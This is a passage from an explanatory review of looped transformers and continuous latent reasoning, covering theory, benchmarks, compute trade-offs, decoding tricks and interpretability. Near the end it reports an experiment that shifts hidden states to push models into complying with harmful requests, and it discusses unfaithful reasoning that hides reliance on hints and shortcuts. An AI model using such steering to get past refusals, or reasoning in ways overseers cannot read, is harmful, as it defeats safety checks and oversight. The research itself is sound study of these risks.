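A single layer scored 0% on adding 32 three-digit numbers. The same layer looped twelve times scored 99.6%, and twelve separate layers scored 100%. Another task resembles the pointer chain. The model takes the last letter of a sequence, finds where that letter occurred before, moves to the letter after it, and repeats this hop p times. With p = 32, one layer scored 49.0%, one layer looped six times scored 99.5%, and six separate layers scored 99.6%. Saunshi and colleagues prove that ⌊log₂ p⌋ + 2 loops of one layer are enough for this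 task, so five loops are enough for eight hops.

The match is less complete in language models. These were trained on 250 billion tokens, and the 24-layer version had a billion parameters:

| | 12 layers | 12 layers looped twice | 24 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (lower is better) | 8.16 | 7.90 | 7.40 |
| Recalling facts (%) | 8.2 | 9.3 | 11.2 |
| Questions about a given text (%) | 26.9 | 30.8 | 33.9 |
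| Maths word problems (%) | 26.7 | 34.3 | 29.3 |
| Tracing variables (%) | 35.7 | 51.2 | 47.5 |

The looped model recovers only about a third of the difference in perplexity and fact recall, but it beats the deeper model on maths and on tracing variables (for example, a prompt sets a = 1 and c = a, then asks for c). This is consistent with the Ouro experiments, in which looping helped a model combine facts but not store them. Saunshi and colleagues got some of the benefits of both models by training 24 separate layers with a penalty that kept successive blocks similar. That model scored 36.4% on the maths problems, with a perplexity of 7.38.

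They also prove that a looped transformer can imitate a chain of thought. If a transformer writes m tokens before answering, a looped transformer with slightly more layers and a wider hidden state can produce the same answer in m loops, given m blank positions after the input. A counter ensures that only one blank position changes in each loop. Attention copies the previous position's output into that position, and the network computes what the next token would have been. On the pointer chain, the first loop would put B in the first blank, the second would put C in the next, and so on.

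This construction proves that loops can do whatever deterministic written steps can do, but it uses loops inefficiently. It needs one loop per token, and each loop reprocesses the whole sequence to fill one blank.

### Parallel work and random choices

Any fixed calculation, including the pointer example, can be drawn as a graph in which each node is a computed result and arrows show which other results it depends on. The graph's size is its number of nodes, and its depth is the length of its longest chain of dependent results. The doubling method has size seven and depth three, counting only the results needed for A's final answer.

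*A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2025) proves that written reasoning can evaluate such a graph in a number of steps proportional to its size, while loops or continuous thoughts need only a number proportional to its depth. It also proves that latent reasoning can do strictly more than written reasoning in the same number of steps on problems that parallel computers can solve quickly, again assuming that the relevant complexity classes differ.

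To do this, the latent model may need parameters that grow in proportion to the size of the graph, because it has to compute many nodes at once. The theorem also allows a different network for each input length, whereas a developer has to train one network for all lengths. The result is therefore further from practice than Merrill and Sabharwal's, which uses the same weights for every length.

In Xu and Sato's experiments, a looped transformer evaluated arithmetic expressions with 99.4% accuracy after four loops. A written chain reached 48.2% with 32 steps and 82.5% with 64. On a problem similar to the cup problem, with 64 moves, six loops and 32 written steps both reached 100%. Written steps did slightly better on edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one string into another, reaching 94.8% after 64 steps compared with 90.7% after eight loops.

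Counting steps this way favors loops, because each loop recomputes every position, while writing a token reuses cached results. Xu and Sato reply that the two take similar time in practice, because modern chips handle the parallel work well. They tested only loops because they found them easier to train than Coconut.

Written reasoning has its own advantage on problems where random choices help. One such problem is estimating how many of a huge number of possible settings satisfy a logical formula. Checking them all would take too long, but a program can try settings at random and see how often they work. A model that samples its written steps gets new random choices as it reasons. The latent models that Xu and Sato analyze compute deterministically between output tokens, so they can't run such a procedure internally. Xu and Sato prove that written reasoning can therefore approximate some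 counts, and sample from some distributions, that these latent models can't.

The theorem depends on the assumption that randomized algorithms can efficiently approximate some counts that deterministic algorithms cannot. This assumption is shakier than the others because many complexity theorists suspect that efficient algorithms can do without randomness. If they are right, the separation would disappear. The advantage also comes from sampling rather than from words, so the theorem does not cover a model like NF-CoT, which samples its continuous thoughts.

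### Several paths in one vector

Coconut's developers suggested that a continuous thought could hold several branches of a search at once. Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, show exactly how this could work. (Hanlin Zhu, the first author, is not the Rui-Jie Zhu behind Ouro.)

The prompt lists the links in a graph, a starting point and two possible destinations, and the model must decide which destination is reachable. Each point v has its own token, with vector u_v. If V_c is the set of points reachable within c steps, the construction makes thought number c equal to

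t_c = (1 / √|V_c|) · Σ u_v, summed over all v in V_c

Two layers are enough to compute the next thought from this one:

1. Attention in the first layer copies the two ends of each link to a marker token for that link.
2. Attention in the second layer matches the current thought against all the links at once. It selects those that start at a point already in the thought, and adds the points they lead to.
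3. A feed-forward step removes faint traces of other points and gives the remaining ones equal weight.

Finally, the model checks which destination is more strongly present in the last thought. The whole process takes D thoughts, where D is the largest number of steps between connected points.

On the pointer chain, the first thought would contain A and B, the second A, B and C, and so on until the eighth included the letter I. This is no faster than writing the letters down. Superposition helps when a path branches, because the model follows all the branches at once, but it still advances one step at a time. Doubling also needs an updated pointer for every item, whereas here only the newest thought changes.

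The construction requires the token vectors to be exactly perpendicular, so the hidden state must have at least as many numbers as the vocabulary has tokens. For Llama 3 that would mean more than 128,000 numbers instead of 4,096. Zhu and colleagues think nearly perpendicular vectors could allow a smaller hidden state. The construction also sets a maximum input length. It requires that exactly one destination be reachable, so the model only has to compare two signals.

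The comparison with written reasoning is weaker than people sometimes suggest. The best known method for a fixed-depth transformer takes about n² written steps on a graph with n points, but nobody had shown that the transformer needs that many.

A small model does learn something like this search. Zhu and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on ProsQA problems with three or four steps. With continuous thoughts, the model was nearly always right. With written steps, accuracy was about 75% with two layers and 83% with twelve. Pause tokens did nearly as well as Coconut on ProsQA, so the model's attention is better evidence of a search than its accuracy is. At the first thought, the attention score averaged 2.12 for links that started at a reachable point and 0.04 for the others. By the fourth, the average for links from reachable points had fallen to 0.29, while links on the correct path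 still scored 2.23. So the search starts broad and narrows, perhaps because the training examples contained only correct paths. *Emergence of Superposition* (2025) explains the breadth in a simplified model, where training keeps the preference for any one link from growing too strong.

### What training finds

All these theorems show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. Questions that require two facts are a good test of whether it does.

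A model can answer "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?" by retrieving John Lennon and then his spouse. An ordinary transformer may run out of layers before it finishes, or it may store the fact about Lennon's spouse only in layers before the one where it retrieves Lennon. A looped transformer uses the same layers again, so the fact should be available for both steps.

In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on 40,000 invented facts. They used 95% of the facts in two-step training questions and presented the other 5% only individually. Ordinary transformers never learned to combine the facts they had seen only individually. Looped transformers first memorised the training questions, then learned to answer new questions about the facts used in them, and could combine the remaining facts only after thousands of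 passes through the data.

On longer chains, a four-layer block trained with six loops learned to answer questions of up to 13 steps, and one trained with eight loops learned up to 16. Counting repeats, both used about two layers per step, so the model seems to follow the chain one link at a time, as in the left half of the pointer table. Doubling would be hard here because the facts are in the weights, and the model can't easily join two steps before computing where the first one leads. *Inside the Loop* (2026) examines the mechanism that looped transformers learn for a related task, traversing a permutation.

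Running more loops after training extended the range from 13 steps to 17 in one case and from 16 to 24 in another. Too many loops lowered the model's confidence in the right answer, the same overthinking found in Ouro and TRM. Supplying the input again on every loop didn't prevent this.

In *DiscoLoop*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test with two separate sets of 500 invented people and places. They taught a looped model all the facts about both sets but trained it on two-step questions about only one. The model correctly answered 71.1% of new questions about that set and 8.3% of those about the other.

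The model could recall any single fact in one loop, and after the first loop its hidden state gave the correct intermediate answer a probability of almost 1. But that hidden state pointed in quite a different direction from the token vector for the same name (their cosine similarity was about 0.3, where 1 means the same direction). The layers had learned to look up facts from token vectors, so the second loop couldn't reliably use the name in this form.

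Fu and colleagues tested this by blending the hidden state about equally with the token vector for its most likely name. With no further training, accuracy on both sets rose to nearly 100%. Having the model write the name would have had the same effect, because a written token always enters the network as its own vector.

Their DiscoLoop design builds the repair into the loop. After each pass, it adds a weighted mixture of token vectors, like the one in Soft Thinking, but also keeps the hidden state. When they put the facts into English sentences, DiscoLoop correctly answered about 95% of questions about the unpractised set. Kohli and colleagues had more success with plain loops, perhaps because they trained on far more two-step questions and their unpractised facts belonged to the same network of people and places as the rest.

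The benefit for general language modelling was modest. In models with 440 million parameters, DiscoLoop averaged 50.5% on seven benchmarks, compared with 49.3% for a plain loop.

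## Do these designs give more accurate and reliable answers?

Much of the case for internal reasoning rests on a suspicion that models can't stay accurate while writing one token at a time. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, gives the best-known version of this argument. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the text outside the set of correct answers. If this happens independently at every token, the probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is

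P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If each token independently has a 1% chance of making the answer wrong (e = 0.01), a 100-token answer is correct 37% of the time, and a 1,000-token answer about once in 23,000 attempts. LeCun concludes that only a major redesign could fix this. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports the same argument from September 2025.

The arithmetic is sound, but it depends on three assumptions, which Miranda (2026) sets out in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*: the error rate is the same at every token, errors are independent of each other, and the model cannot recover from an error. Sawtell-Rickson (2025) notes in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption.

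Recovery from errors makes the biggest difference. Suppose a model goes wrong with probability 0.01 at each step and, once wrong, recovers with probability 0.1 at each step. The chance that it is correct at a given step then settles at 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.01), or about 91%, however long the text gets. Miranda proposes testing whether a formula that includes recovery fits real success rates better than LeCun's does.

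A defender of the formula could define an error as a token from which the model can't recover. A wrong sum in a chain of thought then wouldn't count if the model might still notice it, so e would be much smaller than the rate at which models write false things. The value of e could even fall as the text gets longer, if the model uses the extra tokens for checking.

### What happens on long tasks

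*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tested the assumptions with a task that needs no planning. Each model received a dictionary that assigns numbers to words. On every turn it received a word, and had to look up that word's number and add it to a running total. Most models got the first turn right almost every time. But when they had to answer without writing any reasoning, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake.

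Errors here compounded faster than LeCun's formula predicts, because the error rate rose as the task went on. It rose partly because the text grew longer and partly because of the mistakes themselves. When Sinha and colleagues put more wrong totals into the history, accuracy at turn 100 fell further, and making the model larger didn't help. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar sharp drop in accuracy on repetitive tasks, typically after 10 to 300 items. When errors depend on each other, accuracy can evidently be worse than the formula predicts, as well as better.

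Models that reasoned in writing before answering weren't affected by earlier mistakes in the history, and they could do many more steps in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps when it had to answer directly, while R1, its reasoning counterpart, completed over 100 and OpenAI's GPT-5 completed over 2,100. The tests date from 2025, and newer models have since replaced all three.

Sinha and colleagues also turn the formula around. If p is the accuracy of one step, the number of steps a model can complete with probability s is

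H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that is 99% accurate per step has an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error, and raising its accuracy to 99.9% increases that to 693 steps. So even if all of LeCun's assumptions held, the limit on length would keep rising as models improved.

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, object to the assumption that all tokens carry the same risk. They cite a measurement that only about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depend meaningfully on distant context. If k of the n tokens are "key" in this sense, their formula is

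P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ · (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where e_non, the error rate for the other tokens, is close to zero. Concentrating the risk doesn't help by itself. If a 100-token text has nine key tokens and each is wrong 11% of the time, the text is still correct only 35% of the time. The formula becomes more optimistic than LeCun's only if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text. Arbuzov and colleagues think it does, but they acknowledge that nobody has measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark.

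Researchers can test recovery more directly by inserting a mistake into a model's reasoning and letting the model continue. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses wrong sums such as 3 + 4 = 6, and *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) tries several kinds of disruption at fixed points. A correct final answer doesn't prove that the model fixed the mistake, so *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes self-correction from "silent bypass", where the model reaches the right answer because it wasn't relying on the written step. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026), four open models corrected fewer than 40% of errors even when the researchers had located the error for them, though none was a specialised reasoning model.

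### Small errors in hidden states

Errors still compound when the reasoning moves into vectors. Zou, Xiong and Liu (2026), in *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought*, argue that this move removes a useful safeguard, the choice of a token at each step. Suppose a model is about to write "8" with 90% confidence, and a little noise in the hidden state lowers this to 85%. If the model picks its most likely token, it still writes "8", and the next step receives the same input vector as it would have without the noise, whereas a continuous thought would have passed the noise on.

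For a chain of M thoughts, they give the expected squared error as

(1 − L²ᴹ) / (1 − L²) · dσ²

Here dσ² is the error each step adds, and L is the factor by which each step magnifies a difference in the state. With L = 1.1, the error after 64 thoughts is nearly a million times the error from one step. With L = 0.9, it levels off at about five times the error from one step. Zou and colleagues stress that error accumulates in both cases, but that limit may well be low enough to be harmless. Parcae's constraint on its loop is meant to provide the same kind of stability.

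Written tokens are also a less complete safeguard than this argument suggests, because later positions still attend to cached hidden states and any noise they contain. If the noise is large enough to turn the 8 into a 9, the text itself contains the wrong digit.

The paper uses the argument to explain why Coconut did worse than written reasoning on GSM8K and better on ProsQA. On this account, keeping several options open helps with searching but hurts precise calculation. The explanation is doubtful for ProsQA, because Coconut's curriculum worked almost as well there without continuous thoughts. It is also weaker for GSM8K, because the gap did not persist in later designs.

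### What should a fair comparison hold equal?

Looped models look best when compared with ordinary models that have the same number of parameters. The parameter count determines how much memory the weights need, but it is a poor guide to how much computation a model does when it uses each parameter several times. Training compute matters to whoever pays for training, compute per answer matters to whoever runs a busy service, and latency matters to users waiting for a reply. For models that write their reasoning, the token limit also matters. *SMELT* (2026) also matches the size of the attention cache across the models it compares, because the cache limits how long a text a model can handle.

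Whether a looped model does better or worse can depend on which ordinary model it is compared with. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis, 2026) estimates how well a looped model with 410 million parameters and four loops would perform. The table compares it with three ordinary models trained on the same number of tokens.

| What is equal | Size of ordinary model | How the looped model does |
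|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 410 million | better, at about 2.4 times the compute |
| Prediction quality | 580 million | level, at about 1.7 times the compute |
| Training compute | 1 billion | worse, with 59% fewer parameters |

A phone maker with little memory to work with might reasonably choose the looped model, while a company with plenty of memory and a fixed training budget would choose the ordinary one. The looped model needs more compute, and the difference grows with the number of loops. In *LoopMTP* (2026), looping three to nine times took 2.5 to 7 times the compute of an ordinary model of the same size.

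The limit on written tokens matters just as much for RLTT, the reinforcement learning method that rewards Ouro's predictions after every loop. RLTT did well when answers were limited to 3,072 tokens. But when *Recurrent Self-Improvement* (2026) tested it on the 2024 AIME with limits of 16,000 and 31,000 tokens, RLTT did worse than the original model at both. At 31,000 tokens it scored 56.7%, compared with 71.7% for the paper's own training method.

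### How much is a loop worth?

Schwethelm and colleagues get their estimate from 116 "iso-depth" training runs, meaning that every model passes each token through 20 layers. The ordinary model has 20 separate layers. The looped ones have two input layers, two output layers and a repeated block in between. The block has eight layers if it runs twice, four if it runs four times and two if it runs eight times. Models of the same width therefore use almost the same compute per token, but the looped ones have fewer parameters.

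They then fit one formula to the loss of all the models:

L = E + A (N_once + r^φ N_rec)^(−α) + B D^(−β)

D is the number of training tokens, N_once is the number of parameters used once per token, and N_rec is the number in the loop, which runs r times. E, A, B, α and β are fitted constants. The exponent φ measures the value of looping. If φ were 1, running a block four times would be as good as having four separate blocks, while if it were 0, the extra runs would add nothing.

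The fitted value is 0.46, with a 95% interval from 0.41 to 0.53. Since 4^0.46 is about 1.9, four runs of a block are worth about 1.9 separate blocks. Eight runs are worth about 2.6. At equal training compute, the ordinary model had the lowest loss at every budget, and the gap grew with the number of loops:

- 0.03 to 0.06 nats with two loops;
- 0.05 to 0.08 with four;
- 0.09 to 0.12 with eight.

In a test with about 20 times the largest budget, the gap for four loops was 0.061 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms), which corresponds to about 6% higher perplexity. The disadvantage persisted at larger scale, at least over that range.

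The exponent depends on the design. Backpropagating through only the later loops, a shortcut that Huginn also uses, reduced φ to 0.38, meaning that each loop became less useful. It still lowered the loss for a given budget because it reduced the compute needed for training, so the model could train on more text. Giving the loop two parallel channels for its state, a technique called hyperconnections, raised φ to 0.65. With this change, two-loop models matched or beat the ordinary model at some budgets, though the ordinary model might also have improved with the same upgrade.

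Other groups have come closer to matching ordinary models, mostly with two loops. In *Truncate or Not?* (2026), two-loop models came within 0.008 nats of ordinary ones at equal training compute, with 27–32% fewer parameters. With 8% more compute, one of them moved slightly ahead. *UpLoop* (2026), which introduces looping in stages, reached a loss of 2.74 with 371 million parameters, against 2.76 for an ordinary model with 438 million parameters and the same compute. The ordinary model caught up with 20% more compute. *How to Loop Your Transformer* (2026) finds that two loops are better when models train on far more text than would minimise training compute, as developers often do to make a small model that is cheap to run.

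In a more striking result from Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, an Attractor Model with 770 million parameters outperformed a 1.3-billion-parameter transformer trained on twice as many tokens. Their solver is nearly unnecessary after training, so the advantage may remain when the model is used. But this design learns from its loop differently than Huginn or Ouro does, so the result is poor evidence about looping in general.

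Loss doesn't directly measure reasoning ability. In an equal-compute comparison in the survey *Looped Transformers* (2026), a two-loop model had a higher loss than an ordinary one (2.808 against 2.782) but a very slightly higher average on six benchmarks (42.6% against 42.3%). In another comparison, of models that activate only part of their network for each token, looping raised the average from 36.4% to 39.6%.

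Saunshi and colleagues had also found that looping helps more with maths than with predicting text. Schwethelm and colleagues couldn't confirm this. On maths word problems and simple reasoning tasks, their looped and ordinary models differed no more than repeated runs of the same model did. Their models may have been too small for a difference to appear.

### Against written reasoning

Replacing a written chain of thought is harder than predicting ordinary text well. Fan, Svete and Lee (2026) report in *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* that earlier latent methods could match written steps in GPT-2 but fell behind on maths in models with more than a billion parameters.

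LOTUS adds six blocks of 25 blank positions after the question and runs the whole model over all 150 positions six times. Each block stands for one step of a written solution. During training, the model is trained to predict the corresponding token of that step at each position. In use, it skips this prediction and writes its answer directly from the final hidden states.

Fan and colleagues trained it on 385,000 maths problems with short written solutions. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K. CODI, the strongest older method in the comparison, is trained with the extra signal from *SIM-CoT*.

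| Accuracy (%) | GPT-2 (124M) | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 19.1 | 28.8 | 38.3 |
| CODI with SIM-CoT | 42.6 | 56.1 | 62.3 |
| LOTUS | 44.1 | 57.3 | 70.0 |
| Written steps | 42.7 | 58.4 | 71.5 |

CODI goes from matching written reasoning to trailing it by nine points, while LOTUS stays within 1.5 points. Adding CODI's training target to LOTUS reduces the gap at 3 billion parameters to 0.9 points. Without any training signal for the steps, LOTUS scored only 63.3%. Coconut's gap on GSM8K therefore looks more like a training problem than a fundamental limit of latent reasoning.

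LOTUS also finishes its reasoning sooner, in 133 milliseconds compared with 339 for written steps. When the training solutions were in full sentences instead of bare sums, LOTUS took 141 milliseconds and reached 68.1% accuracy, while written steps took 964 milliseconds and reached 68.4%.

This saves time, though probably not arithmetic. Six passes over 150 positions make 900 position updates, while the written solutions to such problems in the Coconut experiments averaged about 25 tokens. An otherwise idle graphics card can process 150 positions almost as quickly as one, so a single user waits less. A service whose hardware is already busy with many users might save nothing.

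GSM8K problems also have short solutions. Six blocks are enough for about 99% of them, whereas current reasoning models write thousands of tokens on hard questions. A separate LOTUS model trained with four loops reached only 52.6% accuracy, and one trained with two loops reached 14.6%. If longer solutions need more loops as well as more positions, LOTUS would save less time on them.

Programming tests are less informative for this comparison. Grau García and colleagues found that LLoCoT scored about the same on average as fine-tuning on written reasoning. Written reasoning scored higher on HumanEval (70.3% to 69.3%), and LLoCoT scored higher on the stricter form of another benchmark, MBPP (56.2% to 54.7%). But fine-tuning on written reasoning raised the average only half a point above fine-tuning on answers alone, so there was very little gain for latent reasoning to match.

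Extra loops didn't help much there either. A simpler version of LLoCoT averaged 62.9% with one loop, 63.2% with three and 61.7% with eight. LLoCoT begins its answer much sooner than the written-reasoning model, but its overall throughput was only 9% higher because it still generates the program one token at a time.

### Using the early loops to improve the last one

A looped model normally throws away the predictions it could have made after its earlier loops. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free*, found a use for them. Their method, LoopCD, was developed at Apple and needs no training. If z₁ is the list of token scores after the first loop and z_R the list after the last, the model chooses its next token from

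z′ = z_R + ω (z_R − z₁)

The number ω sets the strength of the adjustment. Suppose token A's score rises from 2.0 to 3.0 over the loops, and token B's rises from 1.0 to 2.9. An ordinary looped model would rank A higher. With ω = 0.5, LoopCD adds half of each token's rise to its final score, so A gets 3.5 and B gets 3.85, which puts B ahead. This method relies on the assumption that the loops were moving the scores in the right direction.

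An adaptive version uses a larger ω when the two most likely tokens are close in probability. It raised the 2.6-billion-parameter Ouro-Thinking's score from 61.88% to 73.33% on the 2024 AIME, from 49.6% to 56.9% on the 2025 AIME, and from 64.1% to 67.3% on OlympiadBench. Liu and colleagues averaged 16 attempts per problem, which reduces the effect of lucky answers, but the 2024 gain is still only about three and a half problems out of 30. Ouro's developers had reported 65% for the same model, so part of the gain may depend on how the baseline was run.

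The saving in loops was measured on different tests. Huginn, Parcae and a looped version of Qwen3 ran half their usual number of loops on seven multiple-choice benchmarks. With LoopCD, their average accuracy was at least as high as with all the loops and no LoopCD, and they used 22.5% to 48.2% less compute. But halving the loops without LoopCD lowered their accuracy by at most 1.3 points, so there was little loss to make up. Liu and colleagues don't show that Ouro can solve AIME problems with half its loops.

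LoopCD hurt on some tests:

- On WinoGrande, which asks what a pronoun refers to, the adaptive version lowered the smaller Ouro's score by 2.5 points and the larger one's by 1.7.
- On PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, the larger Parcae lost 1.7 points.
- On MBPP, the fixed-strength version lowered the smaller Ouro's score by half a point on the basic tests and one point on the stricter ones.

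The strength, ω, also has to be chosen carefully. Multiple-choice scores improved over a wide range of values, with the best results near ω = 0.5. When models wrote longer answers, values between 0.2 and 0.3 worked best. Larger values caused steep declines because each changed token affected everything after it, so LeCun's compounding problem also arises in a model that reasons internally.

The gains came mostly from close decisions. In tests of four models on ARC-Challenge, LoopCD added 6 to 13 points on the fifth of questions where the models were least confident, and almost nothing where they were most confident. *LoopCD* (2026), a separate paper from the previous month, uses the same name for a similar contrast between loops and tests it on Huginn and the smaller Ouro model.

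### Accuracy and reliability

A model can become more accurate without becoming easier to trust. If 80% of its answers are right, users still need a way to tell which ones. The model's stated confidence can help if it is well calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the answers given with 90% confidence are right.

Written reasoning seems to improve calibration. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) finds that reasoning models are better calibrated than models that don't reason, and attributes this to how they adjust their confidence as they write. *Thinking Out Loud* (2025) finds the same on maths and other reasoning tasks, but the benefit is less consistent on factual questions, where small models fine-tuned on long chains of thought were often worse calibrated than ordinary ones. There appears to be no comparable study of looped models or continuous thoughts. LoopCD's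 results suggest that the gap between a looped model's top two answers is related to how uncertain the model is, but they don't show that its confidence is accurate.

Evidence on consistency is limited. The larger Ouro-Thinking averaged 61.9% on the 2024 AIME, but its estimated chance of solving a problem at least once in ten attempts was 82.7%, so it could solve many problems that it didn't solve dependably. LoopCD raised these figures to 73.3% and 88.3%, narrowing the gap from 21 points to 15. Without matching figures for an ordinary model of similar accuracy, it isn't clear whether looping makes answers more or less consistent.

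Sampling several written chains and taking the most common answer is one of the simplest ways to make a model more reliable. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a gain of 17.9 points on GSM8K from doing this. The method depends on attempts going wrong in different ways, which gives designs that sample their thoughts, such as NF-CoT, an advantage over those with deterministic thoughts. Coconut, for example, produces the same thoughts every time it sees a question, so any mistake in them recurs in every attempt.

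Nobody seems to have directly compared how often these designs and ordinary models hallucinate. The indirect evidence gives no reason to expect an improvement. Looping doesn't help Ouro store more facts, and Schwethelm and colleagues found that a looped block helped less than separate layers on tests of factual knowledge. More computation might help a model notice that it doesn't know something, but that would need a separate test.

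Direct evidence on how rewording a problem affects the answers is also missing. The closest evidence comes from SVAMP, a set of simple maths problems made by slightly changing existing ones. In Fan and colleagues' experiments, LOTUS scored 75.7% on SVAMP at 3 billion parameters, compared with 71.0% for written reasoning, but at 1 billion it scored 60.9%, compared with 65.7%. A direct test would give the same model each problem in several wordings and count how often its answer changed.

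There is more evidence on inputs harder than those in training, but it is mixed. Kohli and colleagues' small looped models could follow longer chains of facts when they ran extra loops, up to a point, but Ouro gets worse when it runs more loops than it was trained for. Maths models also have trouble with larger numbers. GSM-Hard replaces the numbers in GSM8K problems with larger, less familiar ones. The 3-billion-parameter LOTUS fell from 70.0% on GSM8K to 16.0% on GSM-Hard, and the model that wrote out its steps fell from 71.5% to 17.0%.

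## Can people read reasoning that is not written down?

People can read a written chain of thought, but it may not be faithful, meaning that it may not match the computation behind the answer. A common test is to add a hint to a question, such as a note that an expert prefers option C. If the model changes its answer to C but its reasoning never mentions the note, the reasoning has left out something important. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) cites work from 2023 and 2025 showing that written reasoning can be unfaithful.

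Written steps still strongly influence answers. In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave each of four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters the reasoning it had written for a different question. Between 53% and 75% of the models' answers on MMLU changed, and accuracy fell from 63–75% to 24–43%. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) cut short the written reasoning on logic puzzles and found that small models needed between 47% and 98% of it before their answers settled.

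Neither experiment shows that the steps give the model's real reasons. A model could follow its own text closely and still leave out why it wrote that text, as happens in the hint test. Researchers who read hidden states also have to determine whether the answer depends on the state and whether they have understood what the state contributes.

### Three ways to look inside

The cheapest tool is the logit lens, which a blogger called nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. It takes a hidden state h from partway through the network and applies the output layer to it early:

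p = softmax(U · norm(h))

Here norm is the rescaling the model normally does before its last step. The result is a ranked list of tokens. Brauer and colleagues used this method to find the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon in a row of dots.

The logit lens assumes that a state in the middle of the network represents words the same way as a state at the top. If it doesn't, the list of tokens the lens produces can be gibberish even when the state contains the information. A token can also rank high on the list without affecting the answer.

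Researchers can train a small model, called a probe, to predict a fact, such as the intermediate result of a sum, from a language model's hidden states. They train it on thousands of hidden states labeled with that fact. A probe can find information that the output layer would miss, but only if someone thought to label it. A flexible probe can also learn patterns that have little to do with the language model, so careful researchers train a second probe on shuffled labels and subtract its accuracy. Even then, the probe only shows that the information is present.

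In a causal test, researchers change one of the model's internal states and check how its answer changes. They might replace the state with one from another question, shift it in a chosen direction, or erase part of it. If the answer changes as they predicted, that is good evidence that the model uses the state and that they have read it correctly. An edit without the predicted effect is harder to interpret, because the model may recover the same information from cached states at other positions.

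### Does the model need its thoughts?

Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained Coconut and CODI versions of GPT-2 Small and Llama 3.2 1B, each with six continuous thoughts. They cut the latent reasoning short by inserting its end marker after zero to five thoughts. On ProntoQA and ProsQA, the models nearly always gave the same answer with no thoughts as with all six.

To separate the effect of the thoughts from the effect of training, they also built models that could answer immediately, after written steps, or after continuous thoughts. On the two logic datasets, Coconut was no more accurate with continuous thoughts than without them, and CODI's scores with and without them differed by at most 0.4 points. This result, like Hao and colleagues' own comparison without thoughts, weakens the claim that Coconut solves ProsQA by using its thoughts to search. The model could still do some kind of search while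 it reads the question.

Unwritten thoughts mattered more on GSM8k-Aug, an expanded set of school maths problems, where stopping them early did change answers. But when Dilgren and Wiegreffe gave the same training for answering immediately, using unwritten thoughts and writing out steps, only one of four models did clearly better with unwritten thoughts than with an immediate answer, by 5.9 points. All four did better with written steps than with unwritten thoughts, by 3.5 to 29.3 points.

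Zhang and colleagues found that answers depended even less on the thoughts. When they swapped continuous thoughts between MMLU questions, as they had done with written steps, only 8% to 23% of answers changed. Accuracy never changed by more than 3.4 points.

They also tried to steer the models into complying with harmful requests. They trained a probe to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, then shifted the states just far enough for the probe to classify a harmful request as harmless. On two Llama models, this worked in 50% and 58% of cases when they shifted the written steps, but in only 5% and 0% when they shifted the thoughts. On Qwen 2.5, the rates were similar, at 12% for the written steps and 10% for the thoughts.

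Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that Coconut's thoughts are placeholders is too general. They trained the models on ProntoQA, a task that Coconut can do without its thoughts, then swapped the thoughts on a test of general knowledge. There was little reason for the thoughts to contain anything useful in that setting.

Their other experiments examined shortcuts. They trained a Coconut version of Llama 3 8B on MMLU questions in which option C was correct 75% of the time. When this model answered incorrectly, it chose C about 70% of the time, compared with about 30% for a model trained on the original questions. In another test, each training question came with a passage related to the right answer. The trained model scored nearly 100% when the passage pointed to the right answer, 13% with no passage, and almost zero when the passage pointed to a wrong answer.

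People would hope to notice a shortcut like this by reading a model's reasoning. But Zhang and colleagues didn't put a fully trained written-reasoning model through the same biased training, so they can't show that continuous thoughts caused the problem. Their nearest comparison is the first round of training, before any continuous thoughts had replaced written steps. The shortcut caused about 20% of errors then, and nearly all of them from the second round on. The extra training could account for that rise.

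### Finding the steps of a sum

On maths problems, continuous thoughts often contain recognisable intermediate results. In one example, Carmen does three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each. The expected steps are 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe applied the logit lens to Coconut's states, 3 and 10 were near the top of the first list of tokens and 30 was at the top of the next. Then came 5 and 8, followed by 40 and finally 70.

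A program tested this on many problems by starting at the answer and working backwards. It looked for each result among the top ten tokens at some position, then for the numbers that produced it at earlier positions. For Coconut on GPT-2, the program found the original worked solution in 54% of the problems the model answered correctly. The figure rose to 65% when other valid solutions counted too, and to 93% when the program could also take numbers directly from the question.

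| Solution searched for | How often the program found it |
|---|---|
| A valid solution, correct answer, Coconut on GPT-2 | 93% |
| A valid solution, correct answer, the other three models | 65–71% |
| A valid solution, wrong answer | 24–36% |
| Best of five solutions to other problems | 2–8% |

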